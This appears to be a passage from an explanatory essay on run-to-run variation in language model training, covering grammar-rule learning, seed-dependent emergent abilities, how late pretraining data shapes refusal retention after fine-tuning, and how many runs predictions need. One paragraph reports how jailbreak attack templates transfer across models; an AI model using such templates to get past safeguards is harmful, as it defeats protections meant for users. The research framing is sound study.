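In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary to the front. Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data, but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

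The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged. In some of these statements a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in the unicorn example, and in others the clause came at the end. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of several mixtures of the two kinds, using the same 50 seeds for each. Every network scored 100 percent on new questions of the kind seen in training.

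The networks usually learned the main-verb rule when most statements had a clause in the middle, and the first-verb rule when most had a clause at the end. More varied mixtures gave less consistent results. Even when only 10 percent of the copied statements had the clause at the end, the networks that settled on a rule scored either about 0 or about 100 percent on the sentences that distinguish the rules. Other networks never settled, and their accuracy kept swinging between checkpoints. Every mixture used the same seeds, so this is a clear example of a change in data decanalizing a behavior.

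The variety of sentence structures mattered too. With fewer than 5 structures among the copied statements with a clause in the middle, training was stable, but the networks memorized those structures and couldn't extend the rule to others. With 5 to 20 structures, accuracy on the distinguishing sentences was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the main-verb rule. So adding some variety to the data can make a behavior less predictable, while adding much more can make it predictable again.

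Qin and colleagues caution that these results may not carry over to larger models. The networks used a vocabulary of only 72 words, and the researchers designed the task so that exactly two rules would compete.

### Averages that describe no run

Changing the size of a network can also split its runs into groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. They trained transformers of many sizes, with hundreds of seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of runs mostly failed and another mostly succeeded.

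To see how this affects the usual measurements, suppose that every run scores either 0 or 90 percent, and that larger models score 90 percent more often.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% | 27 |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% | 44 |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% | 44 |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% | 27 |

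The mean score rises steadily with model size, but no single run scores 36 or 54 percent. A researcher who trains one model of each size could easily see the score jump from 0 to 90 percent between the medium and large models, although the chance of success rose only from 40 to 60 percent. There is a 16 percent chance that the medium model succeeds and the large one fails, which would make the ability seem to disappear. The standard deviation is greatest at the middle sizes, so increasing model size first decanalizes the ability and then canalizes it again.

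The addition experiment followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly changed gradually. However, successful runs appeared abruptly at the smallest size that could learn the task. The two groups of runs remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so they weren't just a product of marking each answer right or wrong.

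Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. With 10 percent, the copies split between scores near zero and scores of at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around that level or higher.

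The model with 1.5 billion weights didn't split at 10 percent, but it did split when the share of MMLU questions was lower. Size may not explain all of this difference, since the larger model made five passes through the data and the smaller one only two. The resets are also an imperfect substitute for separate training runs, because all 80 copies started with the same weights in every other layer.

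### Differences that appear after more training

Testing a network on the right sentences would show which grammatical rule it had learned. Other differences between models may not show up in any test of the finished checkpoint but may still affect how the models respond to further training.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a billion-weight language model already trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source. Two copies received web text with different filtering, and the others received mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about values and AI behavior, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, drafts of unsafe answers and criticism of those drafts.

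All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Afterward, they scored within about one point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The pairs favored helpfulness rather than safety, and the models became less likely to refuse. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful prompts, averaged over three seeds.

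| Test | Copy with web text | Copy with safety text | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The copy with safety text did not have a higher refusal rate before DPO. A similar gap appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both copies learned the task about equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the copy with web text and by 6.1 points in the copy with safety text.

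Differences in the final pretraining data therefore acted as cryptic variation, with no visible effect on refusal until the next stage of training. The threshold model may explain this. Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever some internal score is above zero, and the score is 3 in one copy and 1 in another. Both copies refuse, but if further training lowers both scores by 2, only the first still does.

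Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. The refusal rate on XSTest fell by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 points when it came first. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) also links what a model retains to its pretraining. In its mathematical analysis, mixing specialized data into pretraining gives the network different features.

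The effect was much smaller when the extra text made up a smaller share of training. The average difference between the web and safety copies was 9.1 points when 500 million tokens followed 49 billion, 3.0 when they followed 504 billion, and about 0.5 when they followed 4 trillion. These figures include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text, and the table excludes those prompts. One percent of 4 trillion tokens would be 40 billion, and the experiment doesn't show whether a final stage of that size would restore the effect.

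Retaining more refusals doesn't necessarily make a model safer. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and an automated classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

### What remains after models match on benchmarks

Developers often treat checkpoints with similar benchmark scores as interchangeable. Selecting checkpoints for matching scores resembles the selection that made Hsp90 look like a buffer in the six-genotype example, because the selected checkpoints can still differ in anything the benchmarks don't measure.

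The size of the remaining differences depends on how closely the benchmark tracks the trait of interest. If both follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then among models with the same benchmark score the variance of the trait is

(1 − r²) · σ²,

where σ² is its variance among all models. With r = 0.9, matching on the benchmark leaves 19 percent of the variance. With r = 0.07, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy in D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models, it leaves more than 99 percent.

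If models that a developer chose for their similarity drift apart during further training, this doesn't prove that the earlier recipe had been suppressing their differences, because the rejected models might have become more alike over the same period. To find out, the developer would have to continue training some of the rejected models. Lu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fixing their experiment's six data sources in advance and reporting all six results.

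### How many runs a prediction needs

When runs split into groups, a small number of them can easily miss one of the outcomes. If an outcome has probability p in each independent run, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an outcome has a 10 percent probability in each run, the chance that three runs all miss it is 0.9³, or 73 percent. A researcher needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and 299 runs if its probability is 1 percent.

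The same formula shows how likely an outcome could be even if it appears in none of the runs. The last column below gives the highest probability per run that would still leave a 5 percent chance of never seeing the outcome.

| Runs, none showing the outcome | Chance of missing a 10% outcome | Highest probability not ruled out |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
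| 29 | 5% | 10% |

Three runs without a problem are thus compatible with a problem that occurs in more than half of all runs.

The two 410M Pythia runs with loss spikes are a real example. A researcher who picked three of the ten runs of that size at random would miss both of them with probability

(8/10) · (7/9) · (6/8) ≈ 47%.

Even all ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Two failures in ten is a rate of 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent.

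These calculations assume that someone would recognize the outcome if it occurred. Loss spikes are obvious, but without testing the right kind of sentence, a researcher could train 29 networks on the question task and never notice that they had learned different rules.

### When developers train the largest model only once

A developer can learn how a finished large model answers a given prompt by testing it directly, without other seeds. Variation between runs matters when the developer wants to predict a model's behavior before training it, or to apply findings from one model to its successor. Since nobody can afford 29 runs of a frontier model, developers have to base these predictions on cheaper evidence.

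One option is to train many small models with the same recipe. This assumes that the spread of outcomes changes with model size predictably enough to extrapolate. The refusal study by Chang and colleagues gives some support for this, since separate pretraining runs differed by a similar amount at three model sizes. But the Qwen copies split at one size and not at the next with the same data, and the exceptional Pythia runs appeared only at the largest size. Researchers who train replicates at a single small size could therefore predict a split that the large model won't have, or miss one that it will. Training replicates at several sizes would let them track the share of successful runs and the quality of those runs separately, as Zhao and colleagues recommend.

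Another option is to branch the large run near its end. Ten continuations from a checkpoint 90 percent of the way through take about as much compute as one full run. However, much of the evidence suggests that the important differences arise earlier, and the continuations would share those. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a formula to their branched runs, and it implies that models that separate 90 percent of the way through training show only about 18 percent of the usual spread in their predictions.

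Chang and colleagues found a practical consequence of this when they tested 91 attack templates, standard texts that people wrap around a harmful request to get a model to answer it. The template that worked best on one model was also the best for 67 percent of models that shared its pretraining run and differed only in the post-training seed, but for 27 percent of models from another pretraining run on the same data. Testing only late branches, which share a pretraining run, would have made the best attack look much more predictable than it was.

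Late branching is better suited to finding differences like those in Lu and colleagues' experiment. A developer could change the last part of the pretraining data for several copies of a model, put each copy through the planned later stages and measure refusal again at the end. This assumes the trial stages resemble the training the model will eventually receive. In support of that assumption, the gap between the web and safety copies had the same direction under DPO and reinforcement learning, and with a different set of preference pairs. But other companies may fine-tune a released model in ways its developer never tried.

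Using the large run's own checkpoints takes even less compute. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which checkpoints from partway through a run were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the finished model would memorize. Checkpoints can also reveal a run that hasn't settled on a rule. In the grammar experiments, accuracy on the distinguishing sentences swung widely in such runs. However, steady accuracy in one run doesn't rule out that another seed would have settled just as firmly on the opposite rule. In the Pythia runs, the training map also predicted final accuracy reliably only after at least 84 percent of training.

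Developers can report the variation separately for each trait, whichever of these methods they use. For a set of replicates, they can report the number of runs, the share that reached each outcome, the spread among runs with the same outcome, and the perturbations that differed between runs.

Using such a report to predict a larger model's behavior assumes that traits that vary little between small models also vary little between larger ones. This seems to hold for HellaSwag accuracy, which varied little between seeds in models with 1.3 billion and 7 billion weights. But whether the ability to answer in the MMLU format varied between seeds depended on both the size of the model and the data. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers also disclose what a model trained on last, since its scores before further training may not show how it will respond to that training.
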